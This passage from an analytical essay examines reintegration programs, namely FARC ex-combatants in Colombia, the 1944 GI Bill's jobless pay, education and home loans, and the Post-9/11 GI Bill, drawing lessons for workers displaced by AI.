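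Starting a cooperative was also easier than keeping it going. By June, 139 cooperatives had applied for support to make their projects sustainable. The agency had money for up to 95 and had approved 52, which will help 1,496 people. The projects are in farming, tourism, trade and textiles. These figures don't show how many projects make a profit.

Employment has lagged behind demand for it. The agency heard from 6,634 ex-combatants that they would like to develop marketable skills, while the UN Verification Mission in Colombia's *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026) counted fewer than 700 who were getting advice on finding a job. In February 2026, short of money, the agency stopped the monthly allowance for about 2,600 people with formal employment contracts. This saves money on the people who need it least, but if the agency treats future job-seekers the same way, anyone who takes a formal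 job will lose the allowance at once. To use invented figures, someone choosing between a formal job at 100 a month and informal work at 70 plus an allowance of 60 would be better off staying informal. Ex-combatants asked for a gradual transition instead, which would avoid this problem at some cost.

The UN's figures don't show how many ex-combatants have gone back to war. Estimates of how many people disarmed range from just over 13,000 to about 14,000, and Colombia One's *UN Verification Mission Issues Recommendations for Colombia's Elections* reports that 80 percent of them remain committed to reintegration. The other 2,000 to 3,000 include people who have died or lost interest. This 20 percent isn't comparable to the 20 percent of earlier ex-combatants who returned to crime, because leaving a program isn't a crime.

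The new government, which took office in August 2026, has a much more negative view. Lederer (2026), in *Colombia's new government*, reports that Foreign Minister Omar Bula told the Security Council that the figures don't support the agreement's reputation as a model. Bula said that more than 132,000 people had been killed in the decade since the agreement, and that membership of armed groups had grown from 6,000 to almost 30,000. The Associated Press could not verify these numbers. Jenča cited government data with a similar total of about 28,000 armed-group members, up from around 15,000 in 2022.

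This is a serious security failure, but failed reintegration can't explain most of it. Even if every living FARC member who has left the process had joined an armed group, they would make up fewer than one in ten of the 28,000 members. Unless many others are fighting while still enrolled, most of the members must have come from somewhere else. Colombia's ombudsman documented 1,173 cases of child recruitment between 2024 and July 2026, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Jefe de la ONU pide dar continuidad a la implementación del Acuerdo* (2026). A program for ex-combatants doesn't help a teenager who has never fought and lives in a village where an armed group is the main employer.

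Support for ex-combatants is now less certain. *12 signatories of Colombia's peace process killed so far in 2026* (Dorado Suaza, 2026) notes that the reintegration agency reportedly faces a 37 percent budget cut in 2027, and the National Land Agency an estimated 72 percent. The UN mission has raised concerns with the government about funding and about which agency will be in charge. At the end of October the Security Council extended the mission to 2027 to monitor security and reintegration, but dropped rural reform from its mandate (Pulzo, *ONU renueva misión de verificación del Acuerdo de Paz en Colombia*, 2026). Rural reform will affect ex-combatants who farm more than it affects most people.

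### Why a farm is worth less in a dangerous place

The 501 killings among about 13,000 ex-combatants in just under ten years amount to almost 400 a year per 100,000. If Bula's figure of 132,000 killings is right, the rate for the whole population of about 53 million is around 25, so ex-combatants have been roughly fifteen times as likely to be killed. The gap would be smaller if we compared them with other adults in the same regions, many of which are very violent.

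Killings of ex-combatants have become less frequent than in earlier years. The UN verified 13 in 2026 up to late September, but six were in August. There were also 15 attempted killings, compared with five in 2025. Prosecutors have obtained 109 convictions for attacks on ex-combatants, only five of them against the main instigators. Francisco Daza of the Colombian foundation PARES told Dorado Suaza that in 70 to 80 percent of killings of ex-combatants, community leaders and human rights defenders, nobody knows who did it.

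Most ex-combatants will never be attacked, but the danger still changes what their projects are worth. Armed groups extort money from the projects, pressure people to join and drive some of them off their land. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fish farm costs 100 to set up and earns 25 a year, and that at the end of each year there is some chance that the owner will have to flee and leave it behind. Then

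expected earnings = yearly profit × (1 − share lost to extortion) ÷ yearly chance of having to leave

In a safe district, with a 5 percent chance of leaving and no extortion, the farm's expected earnings are 25 ÷ 0.05 = 500. In a dangerous one, with a 25 percent chance of leaving and a fifth of the profit lost to extortion, they are 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80, which is less than the farm cost. A grant would still get the farm started, since the owner isn't paying for it, but no sensible owner would put savings into a second pond, and a bank wouldn't lend for one. Doubling the grant would not solve this, but halving the risk of leaving would double the expected earnings.

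The problem is worse because much of the land that ex-combatants have received came without a definitive title, so they can't easily borrow against it or sell it if they have to flee. The state seized some of this land from criminals, which puts the new occupants at particular risk. A high-school diploma has a large advantage over land because ex-combatants can take it with them when they have to move.

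Meernik, Gaviria Henao and Baron-Mendoza (2021), in *Insecurity and the reintegration of former armed non-state actors in Colombia*, found in a large database that ex-combatants facing more insecurity were less likely to complete the government's reintegration program. Completion also varied with gender and family circumstances. These results are compatible with Kaplan and Nussio's finding that threats made little difference to recidivism, because someone in danger can drop out of the program, move to another city and lie low without committing any crime.

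Relocating can take years. One group of former FARC members had to abandon its land after its leader was killed in 2020. The UN mission followed the group's search for new land, and the group received about 500 hectares in the department of Meta in the spring of 2026.

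## The GI Bill of 1944: income and jobs for returning veterans

The programs described so far dealt with tens of thousands of fighters, mostly in poor countries. After the Second World War, the United States released more than ten million people from its armed forces in two years, yet average annual unemployment stayed below 4 percent until 1949. Many people credit the GI Bill, but it covered almost every veteran at once, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. We can only estimate its effect by working out what else was creating jobs and who was leaving the labor market, then seeing how much of the low unemployment is left to attribute to the Act.

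### What lawmakers were afraid of

Unemployment was still about 15 percent in 1940, before the country mobilized for war, so lawmakers had little reason to think that a peacetime economy could employ millions of returning soldiers. Many expected the Depression to come back.

They also remembered how the previous generation of veterans had fared. In 1924 Congress promised men who had served in the First World War a bonus for the wages they had missed, but issued it as certificates that would not pay out until 1945. The Depression left many of these men without work, and in 1932 about 20,000 went to Washington to demand the money early. Humanities' *How the GI Bill Became Law in Spite of Some Veterans’ Groups* (2014) reports that two people died in a riot when the police tried to clear the camps of this "Bonus Army", and that the U.S. Army then moved in with cavalry, tanks and tear gas and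 burned the veterans' shacks.

In a radio address in July 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt said the new veterans must not end up on a bread line or "on a corner selling apples". He proposed discharge pay, unemployment insurance and education for everyone who had served honorably. Earlier benefits had gone mainly to disabled veterans and the families of the dead.

The American Legion, an organization of First World War veterans, turned these ideas into a bill. By September 1943 members of Congress had introduced more than 600 bills on veterans, according to the American Legion's *The GI Bill*. That December Harry Colmery, a former head of the Legion, drafted a single bill, which added an employment service and loans for homes, farms and businesses. Putting everything in one bill kept congressional leaders from splitting it among committees. To build support, the Legion collected 1,536 case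 histories of struggling veterans within 24 hours. Its publicity director came up with the name "Bill of Rights", which made it awkward to vote no.

Some of the strongest opposition to the bill came from other veterans' groups, which thought a huge program for able-bodied men would crowd out help for disabled ones. They proposed a one-time bonus of up to $5,000 per soldier instead. The bonus would have cost $25 to $30 billion, so Congress never seriously considered it.

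Unemployment pay was the hardest part of the bill to pass. John Rankin, a segregationist from Mississippi who chaired the House veterans' committee, feared that Black veterans would live on it and avoid work. The House voted for 26 weeks of payments and the Senate for 52. The negotiators settled on 52 but then deadlocked over whether the existing US Employment Service or a new agency should find jobs for veterans. The American Legion tracked down an absent congressman in Georgia late at night and got him onto a flight to Washington, where he cast the deciding vote for the existing service.

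Roosevelt signed the Act on June 22, 1944, more than a year before Japan surrendered. The first unemployment payments went out that September, so officials had a year of practice before most soldiers came home. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, training for ex-combatants started before anyone had bought enough tools.

According to Burtin, the Legion later campaigned against reforms to veterans' affairs proposed by a commission that Congress created in 1947 to make the government more efficient, and defeated all of them. Burtin concludes that even these widely admired veterans had to organize to keep their benefits. People who lose their jobs to AI will come from many occupations and may have no such organization.

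### Ten million people in two years

The table combines the Department of Defense's *Selected Manpower Statistics* (1975) with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1944 to date*.

| Year | Armed forces on June 30 | Unemployed civilians, yearly average | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 12.1 million | 1.0 million | 1.9% |
| 1946 | 3.0 million | 2.3 million | 3.9% |
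| 1947 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 3.9% |
| 1948 | 1.4 million | 2.3 million | 3.8% |
| 1949 | 1.6 million | 3.6 million | 5.9% |

In the year to June 1946, the armed forces shrank by 9.1 million people, or about 25,000 a day. The total was equal to a sixth of the 1945 civilian labor force. Yet quarterly unemployment never rose above 4.5 percent in 1946, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate for United States*.

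The government did not time the discharges to suit employers. According to Lumen Learning's textbook account, *The Challenges of Peacetime*, the secretaries of war and the navy warned President Harry Truman in October 1945 that the forces were shrinking too fast for the country's security. Truman agreed but felt unable to resist public pressure to bring soldiers home.

The military also cut its direct civilian workforce from 2.6 million to 0.9 million over the same two years. The GI Bill did nothing for these displaced workers unless they were also veterans.

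### Twenty dollars a week

Under the Act, an unemployed veteran could draw $20 a week for up to 52 weeks, and people soon called the recipients the "52-20 club". Veterans who worked for themselves could claim too, if their earnings fell short of $100 a month:

allowance = $100 − the month's earnings

A veteran starting a farm who made $60 in a month could draw a $40 allowance. This helped people through the slow first months of a business, which grants of livestock or shop stock in Burundi did not do. But each extra dollar he earned, up to $100, reduced his allowance by a dollar, so a small improvement in business left him no better off.

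TIME reported in 1949 that 8.5 million veterans had drawn the unemployment allowance, at a cost of $3.7 billion. That is an average of about $435 each, or 22 weeks at the full rate. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler reports in *The Creation of the G.I. Bill of Rights of 1944* (2009) that 7.8 million veterans, or 51 percent, used the education and training benefits. This implies a total of about 15.3 million veterans, so roughly 56 percent claimed the unemployment allowance at some point.

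The allowance would have cost almost $16 billion if every veteran had claimed it for the full 52 weeks, so veterans drew less than a quarter of what the Act allowed. The Social Security Administration's *President's Commission on Veterans' Pension Recommendations* puts government spending on readjustment benefits between 1945 and 1955 at more than $24 billion. The allowance made up only about 15 percent of that total, and most of the rest went on education, training and discharge pay.

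### Did it pay people to be idle?

Critics had said from the start that a year of unemployment pay would turn veterans into slackers. Colmery replied that the Legion "has not lost faith in the veterans", according to the American Legion (2015). By 1946 General Omar Bradley, who ran the Veterans Administration, was also criticizing men who preferred the allowance to a low-paid job, and he warned that they were putting the whole program at risk. According to Bradley's figures in TIME's *52-20 or Work*, about 1.7 million veterans were on the rolls, the number was growing, and claimants had drawn more than two months' benefits on average.

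Some of the evidence supports Bradley. The official count of unemployed people averaged 2.3 million in 1946, so veterans on the allowance made up most of the country's unemployed unless the rolls included many people who weren't looking for work. The allowance also came to about $87 a month, while the Act originally paid a single student $50 a month on top of tuition, so a single veteran could have more spending money out of work than in class.

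But the veterans on the rolls changed from month to month. *One vet out of eight belongs to 52-20 jobless pay club* (1946), a news story from that September, reported about 1.8 million people on the rolls, close to the number since March. About 4.9 million had claimed at least once, so about 3.1 million had stopped claiming. Only 43,000 of those had used up their 52 weeks. The others had mostly found work, gone to college or stopped looking.

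The 43,000 figure was bound to grow, since most veterans had not yet been home for a year. Mettler reports that 14 percent of veterans eventually used the allowance in full. The American Legion cites the same percentage as proof that the critics were wrong. If it means 14 percent of all veterans, though, that is about 2.1 million people, or one in four of those who ever claimed. We can't tell from the total how many of them were avoiding work and how many lived in places without jobs.

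I think the charge was true of some veterans but not most. The average claim lasted less than half the time allowed, and employment rose by five million between 1945 and 1947, while the allowance was available. The allowance may also have helped some men turn down a bad job and find a better one later, though these figures can't show how often that happened.

### The right to an old job

The draft law of 1940 had already protected many soldiers' old jobs. A man who had left a permanent job to serve could ask for it back, or for one with similar seniority, status and pay, and his employer could not then dismiss him without cause for a year. The employer could refuse if circumstances had changed so much that taking him back would be unreasonable. According to TIME's *Old Soldiers' Soldier*, veterans could get free legal help from the Justice Department to enforce this right.

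The right to return to a prewar job cost the government very little, and it was probably worth more than a year of allowances to a man whose old job was a good one. But it did nothing for the many soldiers who had gone straight from school into uniform. It also did not guarantee steady work, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that an employer could lay off a veteran before workers with more seniority.

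The right also created no new jobs. When a veteran reclaimed his place, the person who had filled it during the war often had to leave, a form of crowding out that the law built in. The right also depended on the job still existing, which a worker whose job has been automated can't count on.

### Where everybody went

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly averages allow a rough account of what happened to the people who left the forces. Between 1945 and 1947 the number of civilians aged 14 and over grew by 11.9 million, mostly because soldiers had come home:

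| Change from 1945 to 1947 | Millions of people |
|---|---|
| In work | +5.0 |
| Unemployed | +1.3 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +5.6 |
| All civilians aged 14 and over | +11.9 |

Employment accounts for well under half of the increase. The largest change was in the number of people outside the labor force. These people were not necessarily veterans, since a veteran could take a job that somebody else had left. The low unemployment rate depended both on employers creating jobs and on millions of people not looking for work.

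The new jobs came mainly from demand that had built up during the war. Factories had made almost no cars for civilians since early 1942, and many other goods were scarce or rationed. Wages were good, and households saved more than a fifth of their after-tax income in the middle years of the war. When peace came, they could buy much more by saving less of each paycheck, without touching their existing savings. Factories that had switched to tanks and aircraft switched back, and they already had buildings, managers and experienced workers. Jobs outside farming rose by 5.3 million between 1945 and 1947, even though the military was cutting its civilian staff. Prices rose sharply, as crop prices did in Burundi's villages when the cash arrived, but American industry could also expand to meet the demand.

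College took some veterans out of the labor market. The American Legion says that enrollment rose from 1.6 million to 2.1 million between 1945 and 1946, and that veterans made up half of all students by 1947. That suggests about a million veterans were in college that year.

### The women who had the jobs

Women were the other large group to leave the labor force. According to Lumen Learning, employers dismissed millions of women at the end of the war, often because demand for war materials had fallen. Others left by choice, or gave way to returning men. The female labor force shrank by more than two million between 1945 and 1946. Some older people who had put off retirement during the war also stopped working.

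The unemployment rate leaves out much of this, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If two million of these women had kept looking and found nothing, the rate for 1946 would have been about 7 percent instead of 3.9. We don't know how many of them wanted to stay. But anyone who judged a reintegration program by the unemployment rate would have counted their departure in its favor.

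Even so, the war seems to have kept some women in work for good. *Women, War, and Wages* (Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle, 2004) found that women were still working more in 1950 in states that had sent a larger share of their men to the war than in states that had sent a smaller share. There had been no such difference in 1940. The paper attributes the change to the war, which drew women into jobs that some of them then kept.

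Acemoglu and colleagues also estimated what happens to pay when many more people want to work. NBER's *Women and Post-WWII Wages* reports that more women working lowered both men's and women's wages, but women's fell more because women competed most directly with each other. So an economy can absorb many new workers with little unemployment and still make the people already doing similar work poorer. The estimates are for women, not veterans, but the arrival of millions of men probably also held down wages in the trades they entered.

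*Shocking Labor Supply*, by Goldin and Olivetti, found that its broadest measure of mobilization had the largest and most robust effects on married white women outside farming. This and similar studies use the number of men a state sent away as a stand-in for the number of women who took war jobs. The stand-in may be poor, because a state could send many men without having many shipyards or aircraft plants. *Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation During World War II* (2018) instead uses direct records of more than four million women in war industries and over ten million job placements by public employment offices. An earlier survey of a few cities suggested that wartime jobs had little direct effect on women's work by the end of the 1940s. The finding that women worked more in states that sent more men is fairly solid, but it is less clear that war jobs were the reason.

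### How much credit the Act deserves

College is the easiest part to put a number on. Suppose that without the Act all of the million or so veterans in college in 1947 had looked for work, and that none of them had found any. The unemployment rate would have been

(2.36 + 1) ÷ (60.17 + 1) ≈ 5.5%

instead of 3.9 percent. This is close to the most that college could have contributed, because many of them would have found jobs, and some would have gone to college anyway.

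The Act also gave people money to spend, but not enough to make up for the drop in war spending. The Veterans Administration's spending on readjustment peaked at about $3.9 billion in the 1947 fiscal year. Total federal spending had fallen by about $58 billion since 1945, roughly 15 times as much. Shops were already selling almost everything they could get, so most of the extra spending probably raised prices more than it created jobs. The unemployment allowance may also have raised the official unemployment rate slightly by giving men time to look for a job.

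Adding these up, I estimate that the Act lowered unemployment in 1947 by one percentage point, and by two at the very most. Without it, the rate would probably have been around 5 percent, still a third of the 1940 rate. Consumer demand, reconverted factories and the departure of women and older workers from the workforce made room for most of the returning veterans. The estimate leaves out veterans who trained on the job, some of whom employers might not have hired without the government's help. It also leaves out any confidence that people gained from knowing they had a year of income to fall back on.

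The Act may have done more for individual veterans than for the total number of jobs. In 1956, a presidential commission led by Bradley found that veterans had better jobs and higher incomes than nonveterans of similar ages, and partly credited the benefits. But the armed forces had turned away many men with poor health or little schooling, so selection must explain some of the gap. *Who Benefited from World War II Service and the GI Bill?* (Collins and Zimran, 2024) partly addresses this problem by comparing veterans with nonveterans who had looked similar in the 1940 census. By 1950, the younger veterans were doing better at work than their matches. Older veterans had gained some education but had no advantage in the labor market, and Black veterans who were not in school were less likely to have a job than similar nonveterans. Because the comparison covers military service and the benefits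 together, it can't show how the older men would have done without the Act. Still, their results are discouraging for the idea that similar benefits would restore the careers of displaced workers in their forties.

The allowance was never tested by the high unemployment that Congress had designed it for. It expired in the summer of 1949, during the first real rise in unemployment since the war. Truman and many governors wanted to continue it, partly because the states would otherwise have to pay jobless veterans from their own unemployment funds, but Congress did not act in time.

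## The GI Bill's education and housing benefits: what they achieved and for whom

The unemployment allowance reached more veterans than any other part of the GI Bill, but by 1947 the government was spending more on education and training. Any veteran who had served at least 90 days and had not been dishonorably discharged could claim a year of schooling, and most could claim up to four, depending on how long they had served. The government paid the school up to $500 a year for tuition, books and fees. It also paid the student a monthly living allowance. A single man received $50 in 1944, $65 from the end of 1945 and $75 from 1948, and married men received more.

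Bound and Turner (1999), in *Going to War and Going to College*, point out that the GI Bill's tuition benefit of up to $500 a year was enough for Harvard. They estimate that the living allowance replaced about half the income a single student gave up by not working, and about 70 percent for a married student. Congress set no test of income or academic ability, and veterans could use the benefits at any approved school or training program that admitted them.

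### Who used it, and for what

About 2.2 million veterans, roughly one in seven, went to college on the GI Bill. More than five million others used the benefit for something else, such as finishing high school, a trade course, an apprenticeship, on-the-job training or farming lessons. Among veterans of the war who had used the benefit, 44 percent of white men and 22 percent of Black men had studied at college level, according to a 1979 survey that Collins and Zimran tabulated. Those shares look high next to the official counts, perhaps because people are more likely to forget a short course than a degree.

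Younger veterans were much more likely to use the education benefit. By 1955, 60 percent of those who had left the forces before they were 25 had used it, compared with 34 percent of those who left in their early thirties and 25 percent of those who were 35 or older. The original Act restricted schooling for older veterans, but Congress dropped that rule at the end of 1945, so it can't explain much of the gap. Bound and Turner suggest that older men were less likely to have had their education interrupted, more likely to have a job to go back to, and less keen on returning to class. Workers who lose their jobs to AI in mid-career may also be reluctant to return to class, but they won't have their old jobs to go back to.

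### Separating the Act from the war

Among white men who turned 18 during the war, veterans completed 0.4 to 0.5 more years of college than nonveterans and were about eight percentage points more likely to graduate. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the military had screened its recruits.

Bound and Turner got around this by comparing men by date of birth. More than 75 percent of white men born between 1920 and the middle of 1926 served in the war. The share then fell steeply, because men born after September 1927 turned 18 after Japan had surrendered. A man's date of birth has little to do with his talent for college, so if the slightly older men ended up with more schooling than the long-term trend would predict, the likely cause is the war and the benefits that came with it. To get the effect per veteran, the researchers divide:

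effect = gap in average schooling ÷ gap in the share who served

For example, suppose 75 percent of one group served and 25 percent of the next, and the first group averaged 0.08 more years of college than the trend predicts. The effect is then 0.08 ÷ 0.50 = 0.16 years per veteran.

Bound and Turner's basic estimate is close to that, at 0.15 years of college and four percentage points on the graduation rate. It is probably too low, because some men who were too young for the Second World War fought in Korea and got their own GI Bill. Allowing for this, they put the gain at 0.23 to 0.36 years and five to eight points. Their published 2002 version puts the gain in the graduation rate at five to six points. So the benefits seem to have had an effect, but perhaps a third of the raw gap in graduation rates would have existed without them.

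The method cannot separate the effect of the benefits from that of military service, and it relies on the youngest veterans, who used the education benefit most. Most veterans were born before 1922, and their gain was probably smaller. Collins and Zimran compared white veterans with similar nonveterans in the 1950 census and found that the younger veterans had gained about 0.4 years of schooling and the older ones about 0.2.

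Stanley (2003), in *College Education and the Midcentury GI Bills*, came closer to isolating the effect of the money. Men who joined the forces after a cutoff date in 1955 did not qualify for the Korean War benefits, so he compared veterans who could claim them with veterans who could not. He used the result to set bounds on the effect of the 1944 Act. He concluded that the two laws together probably raised college-level schooling by 15 to 20 percent among all men born between 1921 and 1933, and that the gains went mainly to veterans from the better-off half of families.

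That last finding fits poorly with the Act's reputation as the law that opened college to the working class. But free college tuition was little use to men who had not finished high school, and even among white men born between 1910 and 1921, only about half had completed twelve grades by 1940. Veterans with little education do seem to have gained schooling below the college level. In Collins and Zimran's comparison of the older veterans, those who had left school earliest tended to add the most schooling by 1950.

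The Act doesn't seem to have raised veterans' pay much. In 1950, younger white veterans earned only about 3 to 10 percent more than similar nonveterans, and older ones earned slightly less. Collins and Zimran also review two studies that followed veterans to 1969 and 1980. In both, veterans earned more than other men, but the advantage disappeared or reversed once the researchers compared men by date of birth. While veterans were in uniform, other men were gaining experience and promotions at home, and the benefits may have done little more than make up for the lost time.

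### Houses bought sooner

The Act also helped veterans borrow from private lenders. The government promised to cover up to half of a loan if the veteran failed to repay, with a cap that rose from $2,000 to $4,000 in 1945. Lenders could then offer low interest rates and ask for no down payment, so a young couple without savings could buy a house years earlier than they otherwise would have. By 1955, 28 percent of veterans had used a home loan guarantee.

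NBER's *Mortgage Subsidies Affect Home Ownership* (2011) reports that the share of American households who owned their home rose from 44 percent in 1940 to 62 percent in 1960. To estimate how much of this rise was due to veterans' home loans, Fetter (2013), in *How Do Mortgage Subsidies Affect Home Ownership*, compared men who were just old enough to serve in the Second World War or Korea with men who were just too young. The loans accounted for 7.4 percent of the total rise, or a little over one percentage point, and for a quarter of the rise among the age groups most affected. The effect was largest for young men and declined with age. It appeared in the 1960 census but not in later ones, so the loans mostly led men to buy homes earlier and created few new owners.

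Owning a home several years sooner still benefits a family, because they start paying off the house earlier and gain more if prices rise. But cheap mortgages would do little for people who had lost their wages, because borrowers need a steady income to keep up the payments.

The loans for farms and businesses had less visible effect. In 1950 veterans were about two or more percentage points less likely than similar nonveterans to work for themselves, mainly because fewer of them farmed. Veterans had missed years in which other men could save up and buy land, and the loans did not make up for that.

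### A race-neutral law in segregated states

The Act did not mention race, and more than a million Black men had served. But Congress wrote it to give federal agencies no new influence over state and local governments, which left segregation in place. Black veterans in the South therefore depended on local officials, employers and colleges to get the benefits the law promised them.

*Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (Turner and Bound, 2002) reports that the Veterans Administration, which was supposed to advise veterans on their options, employed only about 12 Black counselors across Georgia and Alabama and none in Mississippi. It also reports that in March 1946, only 6 of Atlanta's 246 on-the-job training programs had any Black trainees. Across 12 southern states, Black veterans were about a third of all veterans but only 7.5 percent of those in on-the-job training (7,700 of 102,200).

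Black veterans also had trouble using the college benefit. Black students in the South could choose among about 100 mostly small colleges. None of them offered an accredited engineering program or a doctorate, and they had little room to expand, whereas the big state universities grew quickly. An estimated 20,000 Black veterans applied to these colleges and could not get in. A survey of 21 of the colleges found that they turned away 55 percent of veterans who applied for lack of space, compared with about 28 percent at colleges nationally. At Tuskegee in Alabama, about a quarter of the veterans enrolled were married, and the college had too little family housing.

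Many soldiers wanted the education benefits once they knew about them. When the Army surveyed enlisted men in 1944, only 7 percent planned to get more education or training. After the Army told them about the benefits, 29 percent of white men and 43 percent of Black men were definitely interested.

Turner and Bound then used the date-of-birth method to estimate how much college different groups had gained:

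| Veterans | Extra years of college | Rise in graduation rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.14 | 3.5 points |
| Black, born outside the South | 0.30–0.41 | 6–8 points |
| Black, born in the South | No measurable gain | No measurable gain |

Under the same law and with the same benefits, Black veterans born in the North gained at least as much education as white veterans, while census data show no detectable gain for those born in the South. This fits well with the evidence on college places. But the samples are small, so the study could have missed a modest gain in the South. Place of birth is also a rough guide to where a man could study, since nearly 40 percent of southern-born Black men of this age had moved north by 1960.

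Black veterans used the education benefit mostly outside college. Collins and Zimran found that by 1950 Black veterans had gained more schooling, relative to similar nonveterans, than white veterans had. Among younger men whose fathers had less than nine years of schooling, the gain was about one grade for Black veterans and 0.3 to 0.5 for white veterans. Black veterans still lagged behind similar nonveterans in finding work, since extra schooling was not enough where employers would not hire them.

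The effect on wealth is harder to trace, partly because the 1950 census files that researchers can link to earlier records don't include home ownership. In the 1979 survey, 89 percent of white veterans and 66 percent of Black veterans had bought a home at some point. Among those buyers, 44 percent of white veterans and 43 percent of Black veterans had used a veterans' loan. So about 39 percent of all white veterans had a government-backed loan, compared with 28 percent of Black veterans. Veterans could use the guarantee only if a lender agreed to make the loan and an owner agreed to sell the house, and the Act left both decisions in private hands. Since a house is the largest thing most families own, this gap probably widened the difference in wealth, though the survey data aren't enough to estimate by how much.

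### Schools that lived on tuition payments

Paying schools directly also gave veterans no reason to look for cheaper courses, since one that cost $200 a year and one that cost $500 were both free to them. Schools therefore had every reason to charge the maximum. Veterans received their living allowance for as long as they stayed enrolled, whether or not they were learning much.

Many new for-profit trade schools opened to take advantage of this. Some overcharged for tuition and tools, falsified attendance records, or taught men trades that had no vacancies, much as the courses in Sierra Leone later trained too many carpenters. In 1950 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat, which found that the abuses were widespread.

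The 1952 Act for Korean War veterans dropped the tuition payment and gave each student one monthly allowance of $110 to $160, from which he had to pay his own fees. An unmarried man received $990 over a nine-month year. He kept $790 of it if he took a $200 course and $490 if he took a $500 one, so he now had a reason to ask whether the more expensive course was worth it. Congress also stopped paying for most courses at for-profit trade schools where the government was covering the fees of more than 85 percent of the students, so these schools had to attract at least a few people willing to spend their own money.

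Under these rules, an expensive university was no longer free, so a poor veteran with the grades for Harvard was worse off than he would have been in 1946. Neither rule measures whether graduates find work.

### The Post-9/11 GI Bill

In 2008 Congress went back to paying colleges directly. The Post-9/11 GI Bill, which took effect in August 2009, covered tuition up to the highest in-state rate at any public college in the state. It also paid a monthly housing allowance that varied by college location, from $630 in parts of Oklahoma and Louisiana to $2,512 around San Francisco. The law roughly doubled the maximum benefit.

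Barr, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *You Can't Handle The Truth*, combined Army personnel files with tax records to see what the extra money did. They compared soldiers who left the Army in 2008 and 2009, just in time for the new benefit, with those who left in 2003 and 2004. To allow for anything else that had changed in between, such as the recession, they did the same for soldiers with a "general" discharge, a grade below honorable that disqualifies a veteran from the GI Bill but from almost nothing else:

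effect = change among eligible veterans − change among ineligible veterans

The averages below cover all eligible veterans in the study, including those who never enrolled anywhere:

| Outcome | Effect of the new benefit |
|---|---|
| Time enrolled in college | 0.17 years more |
| Has a bachelor's degree within six years | 1.2 points higher, from about 9% |
| Enrolls at a for-profit college | 1.5 points higher |
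| Enrolls at a four-year public college | 1.6 points lower |
| Pay six years after leaving the Army | $3,000 a year lower |
| Pay nine years after leaving the Army | $900 a year lower, from about $32,000 |

Veterans studied for about a month and a half longer on average, and the share who completed a bachelor's degree rose by 1.2 percentage points, but they earned less. The extra benefits cost $7,100 per eligible veteran, or more than $590,000 per additional bachelor's degree ($7,100 ÷ 0.012).

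The losses were largest among veterans who scored below the median on the Army's entrance test, and among those whose Army job had no civilian equivalent or matched only low-skilled work. These groups earned $1,600 to $1,700 a year less after nine years, and they accounted for most of the shift from public to for-profit colleges. Barr and colleagues suggest that these results may help guide the retraining of civilians whose skills have become obsolete.

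The loss of pay is less certain than the gain in schooling. Soldiers often get a general discharge for misconduct, drug use or poor fitness, and the recession may have affected them differently from other veterans. Barr and colleagues' result barely changed when they adjusted for conditions in each veteran's home area, but when they measured pay in percentages instead of dollars, only the loss after six years was statistically significant. The gap was also closing, and they had to project whether it would ever close completely. Even assuming that each extra year of schooling raises pay by 25 percent, several times the usual estimate, they found that the average veteran would be $17,500 worse off over 30 years. It seems fairly safe to conclude that the extra money did not raise average pay within nine years, and it probably lowered pay for a while.

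### Where the money did help

Veterans who were already in college when the new benefit arrived had chosen their college without it. What happened to them depended heavily on that choice:

| First college | Bachelor's degrees | Pay nine years after enrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year public | 7 points higher | Higher |
| Community college | 3 points higher | Higher |
| For-profit | No gain | No gain, possibly lower |

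Students at for-profit colleges were 6.8 percentage points more likely to earn a two-year associate's degree, but the degree doesn't seem to have raised their pay.

A larger and more recent study looks more favorable at first. In July 2024 the American Institutes for Research, a nonprofit, published an analysis of every enlisted veteran eligible for the Post-9/11 benefit. Its *In-Depth Study of Post-9/11 GI Bill Finds Better Completion Rates* reports that veterans who used the benefit earned $1,700 a year more than those who did not, after adjusting for differences such as academic preparation. Veterans at public and nonprofit colleges also did better than those at for-profit ones. Veterans Education Success (2024), an advocacy group involved in the project, adds that graduates of a state's flagship university earned about 3 percent more than other veterans with a four-year degree.

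The 2024 analysis compares people who used the benefit with people who didn't, and those who enroll may be healthier or more ambitious in ways that test scores don't capture. Barr and colleagues instead measured what happened when the government doubled a benefit that was already generous. The people who gained most from college were probably going anyway, and the extra money drew in others who had less to gain. The first 2024 report, from the American Institutes for Research, found a similar pattern. Veterans from racial and ethnic groups underrepresented in higher education were more likely than average to use the benefit to enroll, but less likely to finish a degree within six years.

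### Why more schooling can mean lower pay

A year in school usually means a year without work experience, which also raises pay. Barr and colleagues estimate that each year of work experience raises veterans' pay by about 7.3 percent, while the conventional estimate for a year of schooling is about 7 percent. On those figures, a student who leaves a job for an average year-long course returns at roughly the pay he would have reached by staying, but has lost a year's wages. After a poor course that adds only 3 percent, he would earn about 4 percent less than if he had stayed.

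The extra study can't explain the whole loss, though, because the new benefit added only 0.17 years of study per veteran. Even if all of that study was worthless, the lost experience would have cost about 0.17 × 7.3% × $32,000, or $400 a year, which is less than half of the $900 loss. Barr and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about the cause. When they break down the loss, they attribute nearly all of it to lost work experience, but in their conclusion they put more weight on weak colleges and on a housing allowance large enough to keep people out of jobs. Both accounts could be true if the allowance also let students who would have enrolled anyway give up part-time work.

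Some of these costs would be smaller for displaced workers, who give up little pay or experience by studying if they have no job to go to. A course therefore doesn't need to add much to their earnings to be worthwhile. But it has to lead to work that still exists, and they may have few working years left in which to benefit. The average soldier in Barr and colleagues' study was 24 on leaving the Army. If a course costs someone $20,000 in fees and lost income and raises their pay by $1,500 a year, it takes more than 13 years to pay off. A 24-year-old has time to recover that money, but a 55-year-old would be 68 before breaking even.

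## What went with successful reintegration across the cases

The six cases differ in almost every way that could matter, including the size of the group and the state of the country it returned to. The workforce shares in the table are rough because they assume that a little under half of each country's population is working or looking for work.

| Case | People served | Share of workforce | Support | Economy | Best evidence | Result |
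|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 71,000 | 3–4% | Cash, then a six-month course | Ruined by war | Survey with a small comparison group | No better off than fighters outside the program |
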